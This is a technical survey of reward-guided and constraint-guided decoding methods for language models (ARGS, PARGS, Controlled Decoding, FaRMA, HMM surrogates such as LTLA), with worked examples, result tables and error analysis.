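Each training example consists of a prompt, an answer that people preferred and an answer that they rejected. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference into a probability:

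P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(first) − r(second)]))

A lead of 1 corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 to 88 per cent. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the choice people made. It depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

Developers usually retrain the language model to write answers with higher scores, often with a reinforcement-learning method called PPO. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, wanted to avoid that expense and to let users swap reward models freely. Their program takes the base model's 10 most probable tokens, appends each to the prefix, runs the reward model on the result and computes

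score(token) = base model's score + w · r(prefix + token).

It then picks the token with the highest score or draws one at random, favouring high scores. When the base model's scores are log-probabilities, this multiplies each probability by exp(w · r), like the tilt in the first section. But ARGS uses the reward of the unfinished text, whereas the exact rule uses the expected weight of that text's completions.

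Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS with LLaMA-7B on a public set of dialogues that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The average reward was 19.56 per cent higher than with greedy decoding. This figure is hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary and the same reward model steered and scored the text. GPT-4, as an independent judge, rated ARGS at least as good as greedy decoding on 64.33 per cent of 300 prompts. The figure was 54.33 per cent against ordinary top-k sampling, but this includes ties, so ARGS may have lost as often as it won.

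As w increased, the average reward rose up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours short-term reward. In exact sampling from p(text) · exp(w · r), a larger w cannot lower the average reward, so the fall suggests that the prefix scores were misleading.

### What the comparisons leave open

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained only on full texts may give a prefix any score at all. They write the reward of a text as a sum of contributions from its tokens:

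r(text) = r(token 1) + r(token 2 | token 1) + … + r(last token | all earlier tokens)

The score of a prefix is the sum of its tokens' contributions. Training on finished texts determines only the total, which leaves more unknowns than equations. If a three-token answer should have a reward of 6, the contributions could be 2, 2 and 2, or 0, 0 and 6, or 10, −9 and 5. The score after the first token is then 2, 0 or 10, and the training loss is the same in all three cases.

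In their own example, every token contributes zero except the last, which carries the whole reward. ARGS would then add zero to every candidate's score at every step but the last, so the base model would write almost the entire text unguided, even though the reward model scores finished texts perfectly.

The theorem covers only what the loss determines. A network that has learned to score finished answers will still produce some number for an unfinished one, and that number may well be informative. Rashid and colleagues checked this by asking two people which of two cut-off summaries looked more promising. The reward model agreed with them 50, 43 and 50 per cent of the time when the summaries stopped at a quarter, half and three quarters of their length, and 80 per cent of the time on full summaries. The pattern fits the theorem, but there were only about ten pairs at each length, even before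 the researchers removed ties.

Larger measurements have given conflicting results. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the reward of an answer's first 100 tokens and its final reward. This figure is inflated because some answers were shorter than 100 tokens, which made their two rewards identical. *TreeBoN* (2024) found little correlation for longer answers cut at a third of their length. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which used 50 prompts, the correlation rose steadily as more of the answer became available. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that stopping in the middle of a word can lower the score of a good beginning.

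These results can all be right, since they come from different reward models and different lengths. But none of the correlations shows whether ARGS works. The sampler depends on the order of the ten candidates after a given prefix, and scores that correlate well over many answers can still get that order wrong.

### Letting prefixes inherit the preference

Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on unfinished text. They cut both answers of a pair to the same length and label the beginning of the preferred answer as preferred, much as FUDGE gives every prefix the label of its finished text. They concede that people would find it hard to compare unfinished answers. The label shows only which full answer was preferred.

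With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, they show, the scores satisfy

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(prefix A) − r(prefix B)])) = P(the finished A is preferred to the finished B).

So the score becomes a forecast, but of the answers in the preference data. The base model may finish the same prefix differently.

The equation also needs an unstated assumption, because one score per prefix can't always satisfy the equation for every pair. Suppose opening A always leads to a final reward of 0 and opening C to a reward of 2, while opening B leads to 3 or −3 with equal probability. B beats A half the time, so A and B need the same score, which would mean that C beats both equally often. But C beats A 88 per cent of the time and B only 63 per cent. No model that gives each opening a single score can match all three rates, however flexible it is.

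Even with ideal scores, PARGS doesn't match the distribution that reinforcement learning on full answers is meant to produce. Rashid and colleagues accept this difference to keep the method fast.

The comparison used 100 prompts per task, and a separate reward model trained on full texts graded the answers. DPO, shown in the table, retrains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

| Method | Summaries, GPT-2 Large | Dialogue, Llama-2-7B | General instructions, Zephyr-7B |
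|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 full answers | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

PARGS clearly beat ARGS on summaries, where it came close to PPO's 2.41. Its lead was marginal on general instructions (p = 0.04) and could easily be chance in dialogue (p = 0.46). Part of the lead comes from how the two programs choose tokens, since ARGS always took the top candidate while PARGS sampled. When PARGS also took the top candidate, it scored 2.06 on summaries, still well ahead of ARGS, but −0.97 in dialogue, the same as ARGS. The evidence that training on prefixes helps is therefore strong only for summaries, one of the three tasks.

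Inherited labels can also skew the reward model when a good opening belongs to a losing answer. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) describes a refinement that drops or down-weights prefix pairs whose inherited labels look doubtful.

### Controlled Decoding: forecasting the average reward

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the score of a prefix by what the base model would do next:

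V*(prefix) = the average final reward over the base model's completions of the prefix

This is the future discriminator with a numerical reward in place of the verdict. (V in the first section is the average of the weight exp(r/β), whereas V* is the average of the reward itself.) For each token, Mudgal and colleagues look for the next-token probabilities that maximise λ times the gain in V*, minus the KL divergence from the base model's next-token probabilities. The solution is

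new probability ∝ p(token | prefix) · exp(λ · V*(prefix + token)).

At λ = 0 the base model is unchanged, and a larger λ steers harder. The rule is optimal for one token if the base model writes everything after it. In practice the rule also steers every later token, so the finished texts do not follow p(text) · exp(λ · r). The ratios no longer cancel along the text because exp(λ · V*) lacks the averaging property that V* has. Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the whole-text objective behind PPO and DPO.

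The scorer can be trained in two ways, CD-FUDGE and CD-Q. CD-FUDGE applies FUDGE's method to the base model's own rollouts, with the final reward as the target and squared error as the loss, so the best prediction is the average reward. In CD-Q, the target for an unfinished prefix is the average of the scorer's own predictions for all possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. CD-Q uses the real reward as the target only at the end of a text.

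In the film example, with reward 1 for a favourable text and 0 otherwise, CD-FUDGE's target after "not" is 1 or 0, depending on how the text ends. Once the scorer has learned to judge the finished texts, CD-Q's target is 0.4 every time. CD-Q thus avoids the noise of individual rollouts, but any error in a later prediction enters the earlier targets. CD-Q can also learn from texts that the base model didn't write, as long as the base model's next-token probabilities are available.

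Mudgal and colleagues used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to compare how much reward each method gained at a given KL divergence from the base model. In the first test the reward was the logarithm of a reply's length, which made it easy to tell whether steering had worked. When applied token by token, CD-FUDGE and CD-Q both produced longer replies than PPO and DPO at the same divergence.

CD-Q outperformed CD-FUDGE when Mudgal and colleagues steered in blocks. In this method, the program samples K possible continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest prefix score and repeats. With K = 6, CD-Q did about as well as choosing the best of 50 complete replies, while CD-FUDGE did much worse. Mudgal and colleagues suspect this is because CD-FUDGE's predictions of length were much noisier.

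CD-Q's advantage did not carry over to a learned reward for helpfulness and harmlessness. CD-Q picked the preferred answer in 63.1 per cent of held-out pairs and CD-FUDGE in 62.9 per cent, compared with 70.9 per cent for the reward model they learned from. With either scorer, steering single tokens improved little on the other methods, while steering blocks improved on them substantially but did not match choosing the best of K complete replies. Longer blocks worked better, which would be expected if forecasting is the weak point, because they leave less text to forecast.

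Average rewards are easier to combine than success probabilities. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a program can add separately trained scorers without FUDGE's assumption that the properties are independent. Mudgal and colleagues combined helpfulness with a penalty on length in this way. The replies stopped growing longer but became somewhat less helpful.

V* depends on the base model, but a scorer may still be useful with another one. Without retraining, CD-Q scorers trained for the smallest PaLM 2 model performed about as well as best-of-K when used to steer larger versions. This is encouraging for models in the same family, but how well a scorer would transfer to an unrelated model remains an open question.

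### Average, average logarithm or best case

There are now three different answers to how good a prefix is. Suppose readers don't always agree, so each finished text has a probability s of being judged good. After a mixed prefix, half of the base model's completions have s = 0.9 and half have s = 0.1. After an even prefix, all of them have s = 0.5. The last column assumes that the base model assigns the two prefixes equal probability.

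| Forecast | Mixed prefix | Even prefix | New probability of the mixed prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor: average of s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Controlled Decoding with reward ln s and λ = 1: exp(average of ln s) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 37.5% |
| Best continuation: highest s | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64.3% |

The Bayes factor suits conditioning, which produces texts as if someone drew them from the base model and kept each one with probability s. Texts beginning with either prefix would be kept equally often, so the prefixes' shares should not change. The later steps then favour the better endings of the mixed prefix, and nine out of ten texts that begin with it have s = 0.9.

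Controlled Decoding optimizes the trade-off between average reward and KL divergence for a single token. With ln s as the reward, a completion with s = 0.1 gets −2.30 and one with s = 0.9 gets −0.11. The average is −1.20 for the mixed prefix and −0.69 for the even one, so the even prefix ranks higher. This ranking makes sense if the base model will finish the text unsteered and a bad text is much worse than a mediocre one. If later tokens are also steered, the method undervalues prefixes whose bad endings the sampler could avoid.

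Scoring a prefix by its best continuation suits a search for the highest-scoring text. This is the right value if a program can reliably find the best ending, however rarely the base model writes it. If the best ending has s = 0.9, the prefix also scores 0.9, even if the base model writes that ending only once in a million completions.

All three belong to one family of averages, (average of s^k)^(1/k). The Bayes factor has k = 1, the average logarithm is the limit as k approaches 0, and the best continuation is the limit as k grows without bound.

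### When a judgement can be exactly zero

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single completion that scores zero makes the average logarithm minus infinity. In the film example, the verdict is strictly yes or no, so every bad ending scores zero. "Not", "great" and "dull" each have some bad endings under the base model, so V* is minus infinity after all three. Every candidate therefore gets weight zero, and the weights can't be rescaled into probabilities.

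An obvious repair is to replace zero with a small number, but that number then controls the steering:

| Next token | Bayes factor | Average logarithm, zeros replaced by 0.01 | Average logarithm, zeros replaced by 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.016 |
| great | 0.551 | 0.845 | 0.983 |
| dull | 0.041 | 0.014 | 0.0004 |

A trained classifier rarely outputs exactly zero, so the calculation will usually run without an error. A milder form of the problem remains, because lowering a bad text's score from 0.01 to 0.0001 has little effect on the classifier's accuracy but changes the average logarithm a lot.

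The reward can also be the verdict, 1 or 0. V* then equals the success probability g and is always finite. But the token's weight becomes exp(λ · g) instead of g. This exponential weight is never zero, so endings that fail the requirement stay possible. After "not", with λ = 1, the sampler would write "bad" 64 per cent of the time, whereas the exact rule would always write it. Multiplying by g is therefore better for a strict requirement.

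### What the best continuation gains

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, argue for scoring unfinished text by its best continuation, and against both PARGS and Controlled Decoding. Their case against PARGS uses three comparisons, in which the best answer beats the second-best, and the second-best beats each of two poor answers. Both poor answers start the same way as the best one, so that opening wins once and loses twice, and PARGS ranks it below the opening of the second-best answer.

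*Future discriminators* argues against Controlled Decoding with a hypothetical example of two prefixes. The base model completes the first with reward 6 or −6, equally often, and always completes the second with reward 4. Controlled Decoding prefers the second because its average reward is 4 rather than 0, although only the first can lead to the best text. The paper concludes that a prefix's value shouldn't depend on the base model at all, since the method is supposed to improve that model.

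That conclusion holds only if the aim is the highest reward. For the target p(text) · exp(r), the correct value is the average of exp(r) over the base model's continuations. This is about 202 for the first prefix and 55 for the second, so the first is still preferred. If the base model reached the reward of 6 only once in 100 attempts, the first prefix's value would drop to about 4 and the second would correctly be preferred, but the first prefix's best-continuation score would stay at 6. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) warns that searching for the highest reward without a constraint from the base model can produce unnatural text that merely exploits the reward.

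Rashid and colleagues' method, FaRMA, keeps some of that constraint because it still adds the base model's log-probability at every token. They train the scorer by alternating between ordinary preference comparisons of full texts and a squared-error penalty that enforces

V(prefix) = the highest V(prefix + token) over all next tokens.

This is CD-Q's look-ahead with a maximum in place of the average. To find the maximum, the scorer outputs a value for every vocabulary token in one run, so steering needs one run per generated token instead of ten. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a prefix that can still lead to the best text scores at least as high as any other.

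| Method | Reward, summaries | Minutes | Reward, dialogue | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 |

The base models were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 summaries and Pythia-2.8B for 50 dialogues. FaRMA took about a sixth as long as the other steering methods and roughly matched the retrained models. Its lead over PARGS was about two standard errors on summaries and less than one on dialogues.

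FaRMA is fast because it scores the whole vocabulary at once, not because it chooses the best continuation. NADO had already scored the whole vocabulary at once with an average forecast. Mudgal and colleagues also describe a scorer that needs only one run per token, so the 27 to 29 minutes for Controlled Decoding reflect how Rashid and colleagues implemented it. The paper doesn't report a fair test of the maximum, which would train the same network with CD-Q's average as its target. Average reward also suits FaRMA as a measure, because it is what search is meant to raise. It doesn't measure how far the texts have moved from the base model.

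## Learning to Look Ahead: computing the forecast from a simpler model of the continuation

FUDGE, NADO and the reward-based scorers learn their forecasts from judged examples, so each new kind of judgement needs new training. The alternative is to calculate the forecast. This is not feasible for the base model itself, but as the first section noted, the backward averaging stays manageable in a model with a bounded state, such as a hidden Markov model. Researchers train such a model, called the surrogate, to imitate the base model's text, then calculate the probability of a good ending under it. They use this probability as the estimate of g and still take the next-token probabilities from the base model.

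### A required word and two hidden states

At each position, a hidden Markov model is in one of a fixed number of states, which do not appear in the text. It draws a token from that state's probability distribution, then stays in the state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. If we know the current state, knowing the earlier tokens does not help us predict what follows.

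Suppose a surrogate has two states, "weather" and "other", and the text must contain the word "snow". At each step the model keeps its state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. A token from the weather state is "snow" with probability 0.2, and a token from the other state never is. Let B(k, state) be the probability that "snow" appears within the next k tokens if the latest token came from that state. B is 0 when k is 0, and otherwise

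B(k, state) = sum over next states of P(next | state) · [s(next) + (1 − s(next)) · B(k − 1, next)],

where s(next) is the probability that the next state produces "snow". The bracket covers the two ways to succeed: the word comes now, or it comes within the k − 1 tokens after that. For k = 2 in the weather state, the result is 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.16) + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.270.

| Tokens left | Latest token from "weather" | Latest token from "other" |
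|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.270 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.353 | 0.161 |

To compare two candidate tokens, the program works out which state each one probably came from. Let both states be equally likely for the next token. The weather state produces "winter" with probability 0.09 and the other state with 0.01, so "winter" comes from the weather state with probability 0.9. For "summer", with 0.03 and 0.07, the figure is 0.3. If three tokens remain after the candidate, the forecasts are

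winter: 0.9 × 0.353 + 0.1 × 0.161 = 0.333

summer: 0.3 × 0.353 + 0.7 × 0.161 = 0.219

If the base model gives "winter" a probability of 0.4 and "summer" 0.6, the new probabilities are 0.504 and 0.496. The table doesn't depend on the prefix, so the program can compute it once, before it writes anything.

### From one word to patterns and attributes

Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, used this approach to make sentences include given keywords. They trained a surrogate with 4,096 states on text sampled from a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, without using any keywords, so the same surrogate worked for every keyword list. On CommonGen, every sentence contained all its keywords, whereas NADO had missed a few. The sentences also got closer to the human references as the surrogate fit the base model better.

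*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung et al., 2024) extended the method to any rule that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton reads a text token by token and tracks its progress with a limited number of states. Checking for "snow" takes only two states, "not yet" and "seen". The backward table then has an entry for every combination of hidden state, automaton state and number of tokens left. Automata can also limit length, forbid words or require phrases to appear in a fixed order, and a program can combine several automata into one.

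They contrast this with masking. When a sentence had to end with "in the park", masking added the phrase to an unrelated fragment. The surrogate steered the sentence toward that ending from the start, as in "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

In the main test, TULU2-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, had to continue stories or fill gaps in them under keyword and length requirements. With a surrogate of about 2 billion parameters, it always met the requirements. An output counted as a success if it met them and human raters scored it above 3 out of 5. TULU2-7B with the surrogate succeeded in 92 per cent of continuations and 79 per cent of insertions, compared with 56 and 24 per cent for a prompted GPT-4. Raters scored GPT-4's continuations higher (4.40 against 4.08), but GPT-4 often missed a requirement.

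Toxicity and tone have no such rule. For these, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, use a very simple classifier, in which every token has a weight between 0 and 1:

score(text) = w(token 1) · w(token 2) · … · w(last token)

The backward recursion works as before, except that the average weight of each state's tokens replaces the probability of "snow". Fitting the weights to a new attribute takes seconds, because neither the base model nor the surrogate changes.

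### How Learning to Look Ahead uses the base model's state

A plain hidden Markov model has to infer its state from the tokens alone and loses much of the information in the prefix. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" should make "season" and "game" less likely to come next, but the plain model's predictions barely change.

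Their method, Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA), first appeared in 2025, and they revised the paper in February 2026. It takes the starting state from the base model's own activations and leaves the rest to the hidden Markov model. Each token takes five steps:

1. The base model reads the prefix once, as it would without steering. This yields its next-token probabilities and its last layer of activations, which is 1,280 numbers in GPT-2 Large.
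2. A small network, the neural head, turns these activations into a probability for each hidden state. In the default version the head is a single linear layer.
3. The program advances the hidden Markov model by one step for all candidate tokens together, in one batch of matrix operations. Each candidate now has its own probabilities over the hidden states.
4. For each candidate, it averages the entries of the backward table with these probabilities. The result is the forecast.
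5. It multiplies the forecasts by the base model's probabilities, rescales them and chooses a token.

In the "snow" example, if the prefix is about a ski resort, the head might give the weather state a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The forecasts become 0.345 for "winter" and 0.266 for "summer", and the new probability of "winter" is 0.464 instead of 0.504. The choice of word matters less here because "snow" is fairly likely after either word.

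Yidou-Weng and colleagues sampled texts from the base model and split each one at a random point. They trained the head and the hidden Markov model together to assign high probability to the second part given the first, and left the base model unchanged.

This design saves computation in two ways. First, the batched step replaces running the base model on every extended prefix to get a starting state for each candidate, which for GPT-2 would take about 50,000 extra runs per token. Second, all prefixes share one hidden Markov model, so the backward table stays valid as the text grows. If a network predicted a complete new model for each prefix, the table would be out of date after every token, and a 32-token text would need about 500 backward steps instead of about 30.

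The drawback of this saving is that the head receives the prefix but not the candidate, so the differences between candidates, which are all that matters for steering, still come entirely from the hidden Markov model.

### Better predictions of the continuation

Yidou-Weng and colleagues first tested the surrogates without steering. They sampled 32-token texts from GPT-2 Large, 10 million for training and 10,000 for testing, and measured how well each surrogate predicted the rest of a text. The neural head lowered perplexity by roughly 10 to 15 per cent across different numbers of hidden states, and by 60 per cent for the next token alone. The next-token improvement is less relevant to steering, because the base model already supplies those probabilities and the forecast concerns what comes after the candidate.

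Larger heads predicted better than the linear one but took more computation. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tried using many more hidden states with compressed probability tables, which brought no clear gain for the same amount of computation.

### Keywords, toxicity and images

On CommonGen, LTLA satisfied every keyword list, as plain surrogates do. The comparison therefore rests on how good the sentences are. The main results give LTLA a BLEU score of 32.1 against 29.0 for a "standard HMM", but that second figure is the one from 2023. The plain surrogate of Zhang, Kung and colleagues, with 32,768 states, had already reached 31.5. Tests under matched conditions also show a smaller advantage:

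| Surrogate | BLEU, at most 20 tokens | BLEU, at most 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hidden Markov model | 30.1 | 30.3 |
| LTLA, linear head | 30.3 | 31.1 |
| LTLA, head with extra transformer layers | 29.7 | 32.0 |

The head helped when longer sentences were allowed and made almost no difference otherwise. The main reported score probably comes from the larger head, since the development-set results given with that score match the larger head, not the default one.

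For toxicity, they used the same test as Liu and colleagues, with 10,000 openings. The Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, rated the continuations from 0 to 1. The second column below is the average of the worst score for each opening, and the third is the share of openings with at least one continuation rated 0.5 or higher.

| Method | Average worst score | Openings with a toxic text | Perplexity |
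|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.6 |
| Plain surrogate (TRACE) | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 1.5% | 29.8 |

Both surrogates removed most of the toxicity and raised perplexity only slightly. DPO had lower perplexity but produced less varied text. LTLA's lead over the plain surrogate is slight, since the difference between 1.6 and 1.5 per cent is about ten openings. (Yidou-Weng and colleagues describe the fall from 0.254 to 0.015 as a fall in average or maximum toxicity, but their full results show that the figures are this share of openings.) Perspective scores were used both to fit the token weights and to evaluate the result.

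The comparison with GeDi is unreliable. LTLA's table lists 21.7 per cent for GeDi and 25.4 per cent for the unchanged model. The GeDi figure was measured by Liu and colleagues, copied by Weng and colleagues, and repeated in LTLA. Liu and colleagues reported about twice LTLA's figure for the unchanged model, so the table makes GeDi look far less effective than it was. The scoring service may have changed between the two measurements.

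LTLA can also steer a model that describes images, because the activations it starts from already contain information about the image. In a test with Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct on the Hateful Memes collection, LTLA lowered maximum toxicity from 0.249 to 0.188, while an instruction to avoid toxic language lowered it only to 0.224. Perplexity rose from 2.36 to 3.56. The comparison didn't include a plain surrogate, so it doesn't show how much the image information contributed.

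Steering with LTLA took 1.14 times as long per token as GPT-2 alone, compared with about 1.1 times for TRACE. Most of the extra computing time is spent before steering begins. For TRACE's GPT-2 surrogate, sampling 10 million texts took about 18 hours on one graphics processor, and training took another 2 hours.

### Exact for the surrogate, approximate for the base model

In papers on this approach, an "exact" forecast is one that is exact for the surrogate. In the first example, 0.333 and 0.219 are the true probabilities that the two-state model will write "snow". The base model's probabilities may be different. If it writes "snow" half the time after "winter" and 5 per cent of the time after "summer", the correct new probability of "winter" is 0.87, but the sampler uses 0.504.

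Every finished text would still contain "snow". As long as the surrogate never gives zero probability to anything possible, the calculation gives a candidate zero weight only if the word can no longer appear in the remaining tokens. This depends on the rule, not on how well the surrogate imitates the base model. A 100 per cent success rate is therefore no evidence that the forecasts are accurate. A poor surrogate distorts how often different texts are produced and often lowers their quality.

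Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) correct these proportions with sequential Monte Carlo in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. Their program writes many texts in parallel, weights them by the base model's probabilities, and repeatedly copies high-weight texts and drops low-weight ones. As the number of parallel texts grows, the results approach p(text | good) even if the surrogate is inaccurate, but a better surrogate reduces the number needed. For function calls, keyword sentences and database queries, they needed far fewer parallel texts than with masking.

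How well a surrogate fits also depends on the kind of text, so although one surrogate can serve many judgements, it may not suit many kinds of writing. *Learning to Look Ahead* needed separate surrogates for CommonGen and for toxicity. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) describes a new surrogate for mathematical reasoning, because such reasoning differs so much from ordinary text.

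### Which judgements fit

The method suits rules that a small automaton can check, such as required or forbidden words, formats and lengths. For some patterns, the automaton is small only if it is nondeterministic, meaning it can follow several paths at once. The exact calculation may then count a text once for every path that accepts it. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) instead uses weighted samples of possible endings, prepared in advance.

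Token weights suit attributes that break down into separate contributions from tokens. Politics nearly fits this description, but toxicity fits it much less well. On toxicity scores, Weng and colleagues measured a loss of 0.386 for token weights and 0.007 for a neural classifier. Token weights fail in the film example because no weight exceeds 1, so "The film was not bad" can never score higher than "The film was bad". They also capture a character's vocabulary more easily than the character's voice. When Weng and colleagues asked the steered model for Thor's definition of freedom, it wrote about Loki, Odin and a "mighty Norse god".

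Judgements that depend on details of the prefix are harder still. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that the information a surrogate carries from the prefix to the continuation is at most the logarithm of its number of states. With 4,096 states the limit is 12 bits, however good the head is, and doubling the number of states adds only one more bit. That may be enough for subject and tone, but not for all the names and figures that decide whether an answer is correct.

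An automaton has to be able to check the requirement, so for school mathematics problems Zhang, Kung and colleagues required the reasoning to mention every number in the question. On 293 problems where TULU2-7B had left a number out, accuracy rose from 24.9 to 28.3 per cent, or about ten more correct answers.

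## How errors in the forecast distort the text

Every method so far replaces the success probability g in the exact rule with an estimate. The size of the error poorly predicts how much it distorts the text. Halving every estimate leaves the text unchanged, but a 10 per cent error that always occurs with the same token can visibly distort a long text.

### Which errors cancel at a single token

An error factor shared by all candidates cancels when the sampler rescales their probabilities, as the first section explained. If the factors differ, the resulting odds of one candidate against another are the correct odds times the ratio of their error factors.

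In the film example, suppose that only the estimate for "not" is wrong, at 0.6 instead of 0.4. The odds of "not" against "great" rise by half. The probability of "not" rises from 0.408 to 0.508, while that of "great" falls from 0.551 to 0.458 and that of the third word from 0.041 to 0.034. An exponent above 1 magnifies differences in error between words. GeDi's ω of 30 would turn a 10 per cent difference between two error factors into a factor of 17.

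Small absolute errors matter most when success is rare. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely before steering, with success probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001. The exact rule makes the first token ten times as likely as the second. If both estimates are too high by 0.01, they become 0.02 and 0.011, and the first token is only 1.8 times as likely. If the true probabilities were 0.5 and 0.05, the same error would still leave the first token 8.5 times as likely.

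This is a problem because the usual guarantees for a trained predictor limit the absolute error, not the ratio. Rohatgi and colleagues give an extreme case, in which the base model writes random bits and only one sequence is good. Suppose that sequence has 64 bits, and the estimate is exact for prefixes longer than 32 bits but zero for all others. The estimate is never wrong by more than one part in four billion. But it doesn't help with the first half of the sequence, so a sampler would need billions of guesses to find any estimate above zero.

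### How errors add up over a text

Meng and colleagues prove two limits on the damage to a whole text. Suppose every estimate R, from the prompt to the finished text, is within a factor δ of the truth, so that R/g always lies between 1/δ and δ. For a text of L tokens, the KL divergence from the correct distribution p(text | good) to the steered one is then

below (2L + 2) · ln δ in general, and

below 2 · ln δ if the estimates have the averaging property.

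For δ = 1.1 and 100 tokens, the limits are about 19.3 and 0.19 nats.

The proof of the smaller limit uses the same cancellation as the exact rule. With the averaging property, the products p(token | prefix) · R(prefix + token) add up to R(prefix), so the sampler rescales them simply by dividing by R(prefix). Over the whole text, the estimates in the middle cancel:

steered probability of a text = p(text) · R(text) / R(prompt)

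The correct probability of a good text is p(text) · g(text) / g(prompt). Dividing one by the other gives

correct / steered = [g(text) / R(text)] × [R(prompt) / g(prompt)].

Each bracket is below δ, so the ratio is below δ² for every good text. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the good texts, so it is below 2 ln δ. This bound does not grow with the length of the text, because only the errors at the start and end of the text enter the ratio.

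Without the averaging property, the products after a prefix add up to R(prefix) times a factor that can lie anywhere between 1/δ² and δ². The sampler divides by this factor too, and nothing later in the text cancels it. Over L tokens these divisions can contribute up to 2L ln δ, which accounts for the larger limit. The averaging penalty in Meng and colleagues' NADO is meant to keep this contribution small.

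Rohatgi and colleagues point out that an estimate with the averaging property is the exact forecast for a slightly different weight on finished texts. The sampler therefore draws exactly from a slightly wrong target, and the error does not grow with the text's length.

In some designs, the forecast for a prefix automatically equals the average of the forecasts after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. One such design uses the ratio of a fine-tuned model's probability for the prefix to the base model's. It has this property because the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities always add up to 1. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why such implicit forecasts seem to steer single tokens better than separately trained ones. A hidden Markov surrogate lacks the property because its forecasts average correctly under its own next-token probabilities,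 not under the base model's, which the sampler uses.

### A small preference at every token

The limits are upper bounds, so they don't show how much damage to expect. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors can build up using the toy model from the first section, in which a text of a's, b's and c's is good if it contains no c. The correct sampler writes a half the time and b the other half.

Now let the estimate be 10 per cent too high whenever the latest letter is an a, and exact otherwise. The error doesn't grow along the text, because the estimate after "aaa" is also only 10 per cent too high. But the sampler writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524, at every position. The estimates also violate the averaging property. After a b, for instance, the average estimate one letter later is 5 per cent above the estimate for the prefix.

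Total variation distance measures the result. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. In this example, it depends only on how many a's each sampler writes, and a normal approximation gives these values:

| Length of text | Expected a's, correct | Expected a's, steered | Total variation distance |
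|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

Among texts of 10,000 letters, about 1 per cent of correct texts have more than 51.2 per cent a's, compared with 99 per cent of steered texts. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance between the correct and steered distributions grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it approaches 1. If the estimates were within 10 per cent of the truth and also had the averaging property, the distance could not exceed 0.31 at any length.

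The example also shows that the general limit can be loose. At 100 letters, the KL divergence is 0.11 nats, far below the limit of 19.3. A large divergence is not always a practical problem either, since few readers would object to slightly too many a's. It matters more if the estimate slightly but consistently favours one dialect, one opinion or one way of solving a problem.

The success rate would not reveal the error, because the estimate is still zero for any text with a c in it.

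### A forecast that arrives one token late

In Rohatgi and colleagues' other counterexample, the forecasts are correct but come one token late. The base model writes random bits, and the weight of a finished text is e raised to the number of ones in it. The correct sampler writes a one with probability e/(1 + e), or 73 per cent.

Suppose the estimate for each prefix is the true value of that prefix without its latest bit. Both candidates for the next bit then receive the same estimate, which cancels, so the forecast has no influence. The sampler writes ones half the time, as the base model does, even though every estimate is within a factor of 2 of the truth. The KL divergence from the steered distribution to the correct one is 0.12 nats per token, so it also grows in proportion to the length.

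Real forecasters can easily lag in this way. A classifier may detect a mistake only once the sentence or the line of code is complete. A reward model trained only on finished texts can lag even more, since it may put the whole reward on the last token.

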